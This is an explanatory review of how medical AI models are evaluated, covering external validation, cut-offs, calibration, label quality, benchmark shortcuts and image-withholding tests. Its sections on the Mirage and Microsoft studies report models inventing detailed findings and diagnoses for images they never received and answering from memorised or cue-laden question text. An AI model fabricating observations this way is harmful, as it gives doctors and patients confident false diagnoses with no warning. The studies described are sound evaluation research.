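CT-CLIP is no longer among the best models. Durugöl and colleagues compare 14 published zero-shot models for chest CT. All 13 with a published score on RAD-ChestCT, a set of American scans, did worse there than in Istanbul, by between 0.055 and 0.129. Spectrum had the highest score in Istanbul, 0.856, but dropped to 0.727 on RAD-ChestCT and came ninth, so a hospital that picked its model from the Istanbul ranking would have passed over eight models that did better on the American scans.

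Eleven of the 14 models were trained on labels for the same findings they were tested on. Eight used labels that a language model had extracted from the reports, and three used the benchmark's own labels. The other three models, including CT-CLIP, learned from report text alone. Researchers call the results zero-shot because users query the finished model with text, without fitting another classifier to the benchmark's labels. This definition does not restrict the training data.

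Durugöl and colleagues measured how much this kind of training contributes, using their own model, STAT. For each scan, STAT learns from a list of findings marked present, absent or uncertain, which a language model compiles from the report. STAT scored 0.877 in Istanbul and 0.828 on RAD-ChestCT, ahead of all 14 models. They then deleted every test finding, along with its synonyms and subtypes, from the training text and retrained STAT. Its score fell to 0.779 in Istanbul and 0.734 on RAD-ChestCT. Deleting the same amount of text at random hardly changed the scores, so the drop came from removing those specific findings.

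This is the closest the CT literature comes to testing a model on an unfamiliar disease. The retrained STAT still beat six of the 13 published models on RAD-ChestCT, so it evidently transferred some of what it had learned to findings absent from its training text. But about 0.09 of STAT's AUC depended on those findings being named in its training text.

### Heart tracings from three continents

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, tested LuminaECG on tracings from Brazil, China and Germany, none of which it had trained on. LuminaECG is a small language model that accepts images. It reads a tracing drawn on standard grid paper, with each part of the heartbeat in a different colour, and writes a report. The researchers fine-tuned it on 719,828 tracings from the American collection MIMIC-IV-ECG, so it is not a zero-shot model. Each tracing was paired with a report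 that GPT-4o had written from the recording device's diagnosis and measurements. For comparison, they trained a conventional network, a ResNet, on the same tracings.

They scored both on six diagnoses using macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis.

| Test cohort | Tracings | LuminaECG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 827 | 0.840 | 0.470 |
| China | 45,151 | 0.644 | 0.350 |
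| Germany | 4,396 | 0.678 | 0.049 |

The ResNet had matched LuminaECG on American tracings, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference. LuminaECG's own accuracy also varied by country and diagnosis in ways its averages don't show. Its F1 for left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, was 0.929 in Brazil and 0.315 in China. For atrial fibrillation, it did better in China (0.898) than in Brazil (0.765).

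The very low macro-F1 of 0.049 could mean that the ResNet lost the ability to recognise the diseases, or only that its cut-off no longer suited the scores. F1 depends on the cut-off and AUC does not, but the paper gives no AUC for these cohorts, so we can't tell which happened. Suppose that at its home hospital the ResNet scored ill patients around 0.7 and healthy ones around 0.3, with a cut-off of 0.5, and that a different recorder in Germany lowered every score by 0.3. Ill patients would still score higher than healthy ones, so the AUC would not change, but the typical ill patient would now score 0.4 and be classified as healthy. The F1 would collapse, even though a new cut-off could restore it.

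General language models attempted the German tracings with no disclosed task-specific training. Gao and colleagues counted how many of 2,569 urgent findings each model reported. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 9.6%, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%, though all three have since been superseded. LuminaECG caught 50.8%.

ZETA, the prompt-matching model for ECGs, is zero-shot in the stricter sense because Tang and colleagues left its encoders frozen and fitted nothing to the test diagnoses. With the doctor's corrected prompts, its AUC averaged 0.772 over six test sets from three public collections. ZETA's structured prompts made the scores easier to inspect but not more accurate, since the encoders averaged 0.771 without them.

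The amount of task-specific training behind these results varies enormously.

| System | Training on the diagnoses in the test |
|---|---|
| CheXzero | None, but labelled Stanford X-rays decided which versions to keep and where to set cut-offs |
| CT-CLIP | None, but labels decided the prompt wording and the cut-offs |
| ZETA | None; language models drafted the prompts and a doctor corrected them |
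| General language models on ECGs | None disclosed |
| STAT | Labels that a language model extracted from reports, except in the version with the test findings deleted |
| LuminaECG | 719,828 tracings with reports based on device diagnoses |
| ResNet, CT-Net | Full supervised training |

### Cut-offs and how common the disease is

A cut-off chosen on one set of patients can work poorly on another. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a detector for computer-generated X-rays, whose developers set the cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 5% of genuine images from one American collection. On 957 genuine X-rays from another collection, it flagged 568, or 59.4%. The detector's scores had shifted while the cut-off stayed the same, and this can also happen with a model that diagnoses disease.

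Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing a new cut-off at each site. Hamamci and colleagues picked CT-CLIP's cut-offs using 10% of each test set, including the two American ones. This doesn't affect its AUC, but its accuracy and F1 scores there apply to a hospital that has already labelled some of its own scans. The test in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) is closer to a model's first day of use at a new hospital. Its developers ran their CT model on all 3,630 RAD-ChestCT scans with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and adjusted nothing to the new data.

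Even if a model keeps 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at another hospital, the chance that an alarm is correct changes with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

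A doctor in the first hospital would reasonably act on an alarm, but in the second hospital eleven in twelve alarms would be false, and doctors might well start to ignore them. The F1 score would fall from 0.78 to 0.15 although the model had not changed. Some of the spread in the ECG results above could therefore come from differences in how common each diagnosis was in each country.

*ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could detect a leaking mitral valve from a patient's heart tracing, using ultrasound to check its answers. Of 5,442 patients, 6.2% had a moderate or worse leak. The model detected 78.6% of these cases, but only 24.2% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a specificity of about 84%, which looks respectable but still produced about three false alarms for every true one. The model was trained on question-and-answer pairs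 from the same four collections that supplied the test patients, so the result is neither zero-shot nor external, and accuracy might be lower at a new hospital.

The prevalence of a finding differs widely between hospitals. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on six findings in X-rays from three collections. Their prevalence ranged from 0.4% to 9.7% among American outpatients, from 0.1% to 9.3% at a Spanish hospital, and from 19% to 97% in MIMIC-CXR, the intensive-care collection on which CheXzero was trained. The last range is partly an artefact, because the MIMIC-CXR labelling software often marks a finding as uncertain or unmentioned, and the researchers dropped those cases, which probably removed many healthy patients.

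Sensitivity and specificity also varied between sites in this study. The researchers made 36 comparisons between pairs of sites, each for one model and one finding. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that the false-alarm rate differed significantly in 23 comparisons and the miss rate in 24. The two main models agreed on only about a third of the significant differences, so a hospital could not have predicted one model's behaviour from the other's.

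### Why each site has to check calibration

Suppose a program attaches a probability to each alarm, and its figure of 69% is correct at a hospital where 20% of patients are ill. At a hospital where 1% are ill, the same program will still report 69%, but the correct probability is 8%. If prevalence were the only difference between the hospitals, arithmetic could correct the error. A probability of 69% is odds of 9:4. The odds of illness before any test are 1:4 at the first hospital and 1:99 at the second, so the correction multiplies 9/4 by 4/99, which gives odds of 1:11, or 8%.

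Usually other things differ as well, and then a correction fitted at the first hospital may do little. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a supervised network on bowel tissue images from patients outside its training collection. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was 0.058. Rescaling the confidence by a constant fitted on the original collection reduced the error only to 0.054. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven calibration methods across eight models, using eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue images. The method that worked best on the original data was often not the best on data from elsewhere, so a developer cannot choose the best method in advance.

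Some models give the hospital nothing to recalibrate. The systems that Yu and colleagues studied normally return just "present" or "absent". What the hospital can do is label some of its own cases and count how often the model agrees with the labels. With few cases the raw count is unreliable, so one of the methods in the study blends it with what other hospitals found:

estimated agreement = (y + α) / (n + α + β)

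Here n is the number of local judgments of one kind, such as "pneumothorax present", and y is how many of them matched the local label. α and β represent the other hospitals' experience as if it were extra cases. If α is 8 and β is 2, the hospital starts by expecting 80% agreement. If only 10 of its first 20 judgments match, the estimate drops to 18/30, or 60%.

The researchers tried this with 25 to 200 local labels. It did about as well as a simple statistical model fitted to the local labels alone, and both beat a procedure that used other hospitals' data to select the best method. The 95% intervals contained the true count only 87.0% of the time, and less often at the hardest hospital. Collecting enough labels is a serious obstacle for rare diseases, because at a prevalence of 1% a hospital must go through about 5,000 patients to find 50 who are ill.

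### What the labels can hide

Testing a model at another hospital usually changes the reference standard as well as the patients, so the score reflects both changes. CT labels usually come from radiology reports. Hamamci and colleagues labelled the Pittsburgh scans by running their Istanbul report classifier on the Pittsburgh reports. If that classifier misreads a phrase that is common in Pittsburgh, CT-CLIP's score there will be wrong, and the error can't be seen from the score alone.

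Reports also omit some findings, so researchers have to decide how to score them. Durugöl and colleagues tested STAT on abdominal CT scans and got an AUC of 0.923 when they skipped findings that the report did not mention, but 0.889 when they counted those findings as absent. This difference comes entirely from the scoring rule, and it is nearly as large as the gap between CheXzero and the best supervised model at Stanford.

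Datasets also differ in how they define findings. On RAD-ChestCT, STAT, which learned from reports, outscored a classifier that the same researchers had fitted to labels from Istanbul. Most of STAT's advantage came from lung scarring, which RAD-ChestCT and the Istanbul dataset label differently. The two models performed about equally on the other 15 findings.

Few people checked this evidence. One reader reviewed 500 of the sentences from which STAT's labels came, all of them from Istanbul. At Stanford, three radiologists represented radiologists as a whole. Yu and colleagues describe their results as agreement with each institution's labels, not as clinical correctness, and the same caution applies to nearly every figure above.

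Two reporting guidelines cover most of what a reader would need. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Its checklist includes where and when the data came from, how the researchers defined and assessed the outcome, how the test patients differ from the training patients, and calibration as well as measures like AUC. STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It builds on an older checklist that includes why the researchers chose their reference standard and whether they fixed the cut-off in advance or picked it after seeing the data.

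Tiu and colleagues explain how they chose their cut-offs, but they report AUC, MCC and F1, none of which measures calibration. Guidelines of this kind also cover only disclosure. Yu and colleagues point out that these guidelines do not explain how a hospital can estimate the reliability of a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

### Shortcuts that every hospital shares

Tiu and colleagues conclude from the Stanford and PadChest results that site-specific biases do not limit CheXzero's performance. This is a fair reading for most of the common findings, but the results do not rule out reliance on a cue present at all three hospitals, such as the chest drain in patients with a collapsed lung. Similarly, some chest X-ray detectors for COVID-19 turned out to rely on confounders, and testing them at a second hospital would not necessarily have revealed this if that hospital had collected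 its images in the same way.

Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, found a cue of this sort in CT scans. They trained simple classifiers to predict 221 diagnoses in patients' health records from a CT model's output. They then searched 376,194 observations taken from radiology reports for the phrase that each classifier's decision most resembled. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and the coronary arteries was the closest match for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression.

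Calcified arteries, osteoporosis and urinary tract infections are all more common in older people. Age is the likely link, since calcified arteries do not cause urinary tract infections. Every hospital has older patients with calcified arteries, so a classifier that relied on calcification could pass repeated external validations. Comparing ill and healthy patients of the same age would be a better way to detect this reliance.

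## Tests that withhold or swap the image

A CT model that relies on calcified arteries is still using the scan, but a language model that answers questions about images can also take shortcuts through the wording of the question, and may not use the image at all. The simplest check is the blind baseline, the model's score when the image is withheld. With five answer options, guessing should score about 20%, so anything above that comes from the text or from having seen the question in training.

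Prompt-matching models such as CheXzero don't need a blind baseline. They use the same prompts for every patient, so with a blank image every patient would get the same score and the AUC would be exactly 0.5. The baseline matters for models that receive a different question, and often a case history, with each image.

Researchers have run such checks for about a decade. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"…*, trace them to a 2015 dataset of questions about photographs, whose creators reported how well a model did from the questions alone. In another field, where models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some that saw only the second sentence did much better than they would have by always guessing the most common label.

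### Answers about images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested how models respond when an image is missing and nobody tells them. The researchers sent models 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, some of them medical. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The researchers counted answers that did neither as "mirages".

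The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer versions. They produced mirages in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The models invented detailed findings for images they were not given. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a missing chest X-ray and concluded that it showed nothing acute. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke in a particular artery's territory from a missing brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

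Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each. The prompt stated that one image was attached. The model often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a cancer diagnosis without any image. The companies' own chat interfaces detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, until the researchers added the line about an attachment.

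### How much of the score survives

The same study measured how much benchmark accuracy depends on images. It ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images, and defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

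The mirage score does not correct for guessing, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing among the five options would get 20% right, which is 33% of the accuracy with images. VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark in the study, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% on it with images and guessed at random without them would also have a mirage score of about 71%.

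The most striking result calls for similar caution. Asadi and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it outscored all the frontier models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations resembled those of models that were given the X-rays.

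This was not a fair contest of skill, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, and presumably neither had the frontier models. But it does show that the patterns in ReXVQA's questions and options are enough for a model to beat doctors without seeing an X-ray. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

### Why accuracy fell when the model was told to guess

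Benchmark designers have often screened their questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general university-level benchmark, accuracy was higher with silent omission in 23 subject categories, higher with guessing in five, and tied in two.

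They propose that the two prompts put the model into different modes. A model told to guess works from the question and from which answers are common. A model that proceeds as if it had an image invents one that fits the question, drawing on associations from training, including patterns in how a benchmark's writers phrase things. Naming the benchmark in the prompt was enough on its own to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which supports this explanation.

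Another, more mundane explanation is that a model that knows the image is missing may decline or hedge, and automatic scoring counts that as wrong. The researchers did not look inside the model, and they call their explanation of the mechanism inferential. Either way, a screening test that tells the model the image is missing will fail to remove some questions that the model can answer without the image.

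### B-Clean

In the researchers' remedy, B-Clean, each model being compared answers the whole benchmark with the images silently left out. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right and run all the models on the rest with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions, plus the benchmark's training set if it has one, and deletes any remaining questions that model can answer. The results below don't include the optional step.

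| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

When B-Clean deletes three-quarters of a benchmark, luck accounts for much of the loss. Suppose the text gave no clues to the answers and three models each picked at random among five options. The chance that all three would miss a given question is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so B-Clean would delete the other 49% of questions even though none could be answered from the text.

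The filter's design also lowers scores, even when the text contains no clues. For example, a model might be able to read half the images and answer the other questions as it would have without the image. If those blind answers are right one time in five, the model scores 60%. B-Clean then removes every question the model answered correctly blind. On the remaining questions, the model is right only when it can read the image, so its score drops to 50%. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned MicroVQA.

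Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even among those models, the differences can be tiny. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, but led by only two points, or about ten questions.

### The Microsoft stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a longer series of tests on six models, the newest of which was GPT-5. Newer versions have since replaced these models too. Most of the questions came from the image quizzes of two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

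The first test removed the images. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.9 points on *NEJM* and 9.9 on *JAMA*, and GPT-4o lost 29.6 and 1.0. The difference between the journals comes mostly from the questions. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged the *JAMA* questions to be mostly solvable from the text, so a good score on them is evidence of medical knowledge more than of image reading.

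For the second test, clinicians picked 175 NEJM questions that a reader could not answer without the image. Many only ask for the diagnosis and give five options. Gu and colleagues reused these questions in the third test, where they shuffled the order of the options, and in the fourth, where they replaced the wrong options ("distractors") with options from unrelated questions.

| Accuracy on the 175 questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
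|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| Without image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 33.7% | 3.4% |
| Without image, options shuffled | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 0.6% |
| Without image, all four distractors replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| With image, all four distractors replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 84.0% |

GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image. Guessing would give about 35 correct answers and would almost never give as many as 66. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses are common or tend to appear together, or had memorized questions available online.

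GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, but behaved best. It usually replied that it could not see an image and requested a description, which the scoring counted as wrong. In a clinic, someone can fix a missing image in a minute if they know about it. GPT-5 instead named a diagnosis each time, and 62% of those diagnoses were wrong, with nothing to warn the doctor. GPT-4o was not perfectly consistent, and in one published example it answered "subdural hematoma" with no scan. The prompt also told the models to reply only with an option, so those that guessed were following an instruction that GPT-4o did not follow.

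The study's summary "robustness score" treats refusals inconsistently. One component penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, and another penalises it for keeping accuracy above chance, so refusing to answer hurts a model on the first and helps it on the second.

Shuffling the answer options shouldn't affect a model's score, but without the image it lowered the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by four to six points each. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned answer positions. The evidence is fairly weak. GPT-5's drop amounts to ten questions, and when it had the image, the same shuffle raised its score by eight questions, a rise the researchers attribute partly to random variation.

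**Replaced distractors.** Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% with all the original distractors to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0% as more of them were replaced. So the wrong options had been helping it find the right one. Exam writers choose distractors that resemble the correct diagnosis, and the options together can point to it. Alternatively, the model may have remembered the question and recognized it from its five options. Both explanations predict the same fall, because when a question says only "What is the diagnosis?", the model could recognize it only by its options.

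Gu and colleagues also replaced a single distractor with the word "Unknown", which let the models decline to answer, but they rarely did. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Never picking "Unknown" leaves a guesser four options instead of five, which alone raises chance accuracy from 20% to 25%. Gu and colleagues describe the gain as consistent across models, but in their table o3's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

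**Swapped images.** The fifth test used 40 NEJM questions. The researchers replaced the image with one that matched a distractor, so that a previously wrong option became the correct answer, and left the text alone. GPT-5 dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3 from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. (A score of 83.3% is impossible with 40 answers, so each question probably contributed three.)

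In one case the original photograph showed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle. GPT-5 correctly changed its answer when the researchers substituted a picture of endocarditis or lichen planus, but when they substituted one of porphyria, it answered dermatomyositis again.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised which answer went with which image. They concede that the new images, which they found through a web search and checked by hand, may have been harder to read.

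In the last test, models were prompted to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. This lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. Reviewers who read the explanations found correct answers justified by features not in the image, and later steps that reinforced an initial misreading.

### Cues in the questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks, including the *NEJM* and *JAMA* quizzes, for cues that give away the answer. One cue is length. Writers tend to qualify the correct option to make it indisputable, which makes it the longest. In 306 questions with this flaw, the researchers had GPT-5.4 edit the options so that length no longer gave the answer away, while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points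 across 17 model configurations. The models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often, so the edits didn't simply make the questions harder.

Two other repairs had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the correct option was no longer the only one to specify a location or range, and by 3.5 points when giveaway words such as "always" and "never" were removed from the incorrect options.

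Wang and colleagues also filtered and repaired questions to build a set of 1,000 that resists such shortcuts. On this set, models averaged 5.2% from the text alone and 26.6% with the full input. The text-only score is far below chance for five options, a sign of the same selection effect as in B-Clean. Discarding questions that models can answer also leaves a higher share of faulty ones. The researchers classified 70 errors on the new set by main cause, and the largest group, 29, resulted from problems with the question or its data.

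Filtering a benchmark after release also comes late in the process. Brown and colleagues propose that designers audit it before publication by training a text-only model on its own questions. Training on the test set is normally cheating, but here the designers use the model only to probe the benchmark and then discard it.

The designers split the questions into five parts, train the model on the text and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. They compare the average score with the model's score before training. The difference estimates how much a model can learn from regularities in the benchmark, beyond what it already knew.

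On two spatial-relations benchmarks with template-generated questions, training added 17.9 and 13.1 points. The regularities were crude, and in one benchmark more than half of the counting questions had the answer 2. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, training added nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, mostly from knowledge it already had. Removing regularities requires new answers or new questions. Questions that a model can answer from general knowledge are harder to fix because they contain no pattern to delete.

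The study did not test medical benchmarks. The closest medical equivalent is the small text-only model that beat the radiologists, though it learned from ReXVQA's separate training questions, not the test set. Brown and colleagues note that a training set may not share all of a test set's quirks, and that no test of this kind can detect a shortcut inside the image. For example, the audits in this section would not catch a model that relies on a visible chest drain.

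### Whether a model ignores an image it has

A high blind score, meaning a high score with the images withheld, shows that a benchmark is a poor test of image reading. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can read images. Suppose 60 of 100 questions can be answered from the text alone. A model that ignores images scores 60 with or without them, while a model that reads every image perfectly scores 100 with them and 60 without. The two models have the same blind score because it depends on how many questions can be answered without the images.

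The gain from adding the image is more informative, because it sets a minimum on how often the model used the image. GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 NEJM questions correctly with the image and 66 without it, so the image must have changed at least 50 answers. The model may have used the image more often than that, including on questions it could answer from the text alone, much as a radiologist looks at the film even when the history makes the diagnosis obvious.

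Asadi and colleagues report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added, and describe the non-visual component as the larger one. But the size of each component depends on the order of the sums. In Wang and colleagues' study, 13 configurations of open models averaged:

| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% |
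| Options and image | 43.8% |
| Options and question text | 54.0% |
| Everything | 62.6% |

The image contributes 8.7 points when it is added last and 14.1 points when it is added before the question text. Neither figure is the image's true share, because the text and the image provide some of the same information.

Two of the Microsoft results are better evidence that the models use images. With all four distractors replaced, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it, on identical text. In the swap test, a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old diagnosis, which was now wrong, and scored near zero. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, which is poor for a diagnostic tool but indicates that the image affected its answers. Interpreting its errors also requires knowing how many were the old diagnosis, since only those suggest that the text or a remembered answer overrode the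 image.

A cruder swap gave similar results. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, paired 250 questions with the wrong kind of image, such as a CT scan for a question about an ECG. GPT-4o handled 99.2% of these correctly, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B 98.8%, and the medical model LLaVA-Med 4.4%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B evidently recognize the kind of image they are given. But when a question asserted something false about the right kind of image, they resisted the suggestion only 34.4% and 38.0% of the time, respectively.

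Some researchers judge individual answers by whether they stay the same without the image. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model named the pituitary gland as the source of a mass when given an unrelated image and again when given a blank one, so the answer clearly came from the wording of the question. Getting the same answer with the correct image as without it is weaker evidence of this. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats such matches only as a proxy, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, add that a model's prior guess may happen to agree with what the image shows.

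Hao and Floresca took cases that Google's medical model MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then degraded the images in steps until they were black. At the point where MedGemma did no better than a program that always gives the same answer, it still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, even though it could abstain. The rate depended on the dataset and on whether the images were degraded with blur or noise. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity predicted whether it would abstain with an AUC of at least 0.895.

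### Newer models

The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues tested it in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) on 286 questions with images from Poland's specialist examinations for doctors and dentists. On the questions for which they had candidates' answers, the model scored 77.8% and the candidates scored 70.1%.

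On 140 questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% with the image and 54.3% without it, where chance is again 20%. With extended reasoning switched off, it scored 72.1% and 42.9%. Extended reasoning added 11.4 points without the image and 1.5 with it, which suggests it mostly helped the model work out the answer from the text. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 66.3% and 37.7%, because the questions differ. The Polish team also checked for memorised questions, but only in a smaller related model, GPT-5.4-nano.

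One of the exam's questions can be answered by sound medical reasoning without the image. It presents a head scan taken after an injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe an epidural haematoma, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth attributes the bleed to torn bridging veins, which cause a different kind, the subdural haematoma. A good doctor could spot the false statement without the scan, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model read the scan.

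Newer models may also flag missing input more often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results for 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled blanks. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 93.8% of cases, against 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. The prompts were not specifically medical, so the result cannot replace Stanford's 60% mirage rate, but that rate describes 2025 models and is probably out of date for the leading models.

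*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training objective that teaches models to answer when the image supports the question and to decline when the image is blank or wrong. The remaining failures were concentrated in cases where the right and wrong images were hard to tell apart. In a hospital, a failed upload should therefore be easier for a model to catch than an X-ray of the right body part from the wrong patient, which may not look out of place.

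## Tests that rewrite the case

Removing an image tests whether a model needed it. To find out which details of a case an answer depends on, researchers change one detail, leave the rest intact, and check whether the new answer is medically correct. Microsoft did this by shuffling answer options and swapping images, and other researchers change a patient's stated race or sex to look for bias.

Some changes to a case should not affect the diagnosis, such as describing the same symptoms in French or in a more roundabout way. Others should change it, such as adding a fever that turns a suspected migraine into a suspected brain abscess. Evaluators need both kinds of change because a model can pass the first test by ignoring its input and the second by changing its answer after every edit.

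### The missing answer

The Stanford study behind The Decoder's headline about pattern matching, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing exam questions. It replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and left the question text unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions.

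Bedi and colleagues prompted six models to work step by step through the original and altered versions of each medical question, and took a drop in accuracy on the altered version as a sign of pattern matching. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves without treatment, and the right answer was "Reassurance".

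| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering. The article's text lists three of the other drops under the wrong models, and Dolan's report repeats the error, but the table's arithmetic is correct.

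The sample is small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop, reported as statistically significant, is a net six questions. The published confidence intervals also look slightly off. Every bound is a multiple of 1/74, so they seem to have been computed on 74 questions instead of 68.

### Whether people would do worse too

No people took the altered test, so the study doesn't show how much a competent doctor's score would drop, but there is reason to expect some drop. Exam questions of this kind ask for the best option on the list. Washington University in St. Louis' *Writing Assessment Questions* warns that a "None of the above" option turns them into true-or-false questions, because the test-taker has to weigh each option against everything not listed. When the best treatment is removed from the list, it is much less clear that a reasonable second-best treatment is wrong. That may be why 32 of the 100 altered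 questions failed the clinician's check.

Students find questions harder when "None of the above" is an option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which average scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when it was the right answer. In an experiment with 128 students, *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* also found that the option made a test more difficult. According to the abstract of *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, virtually all published findings agree.

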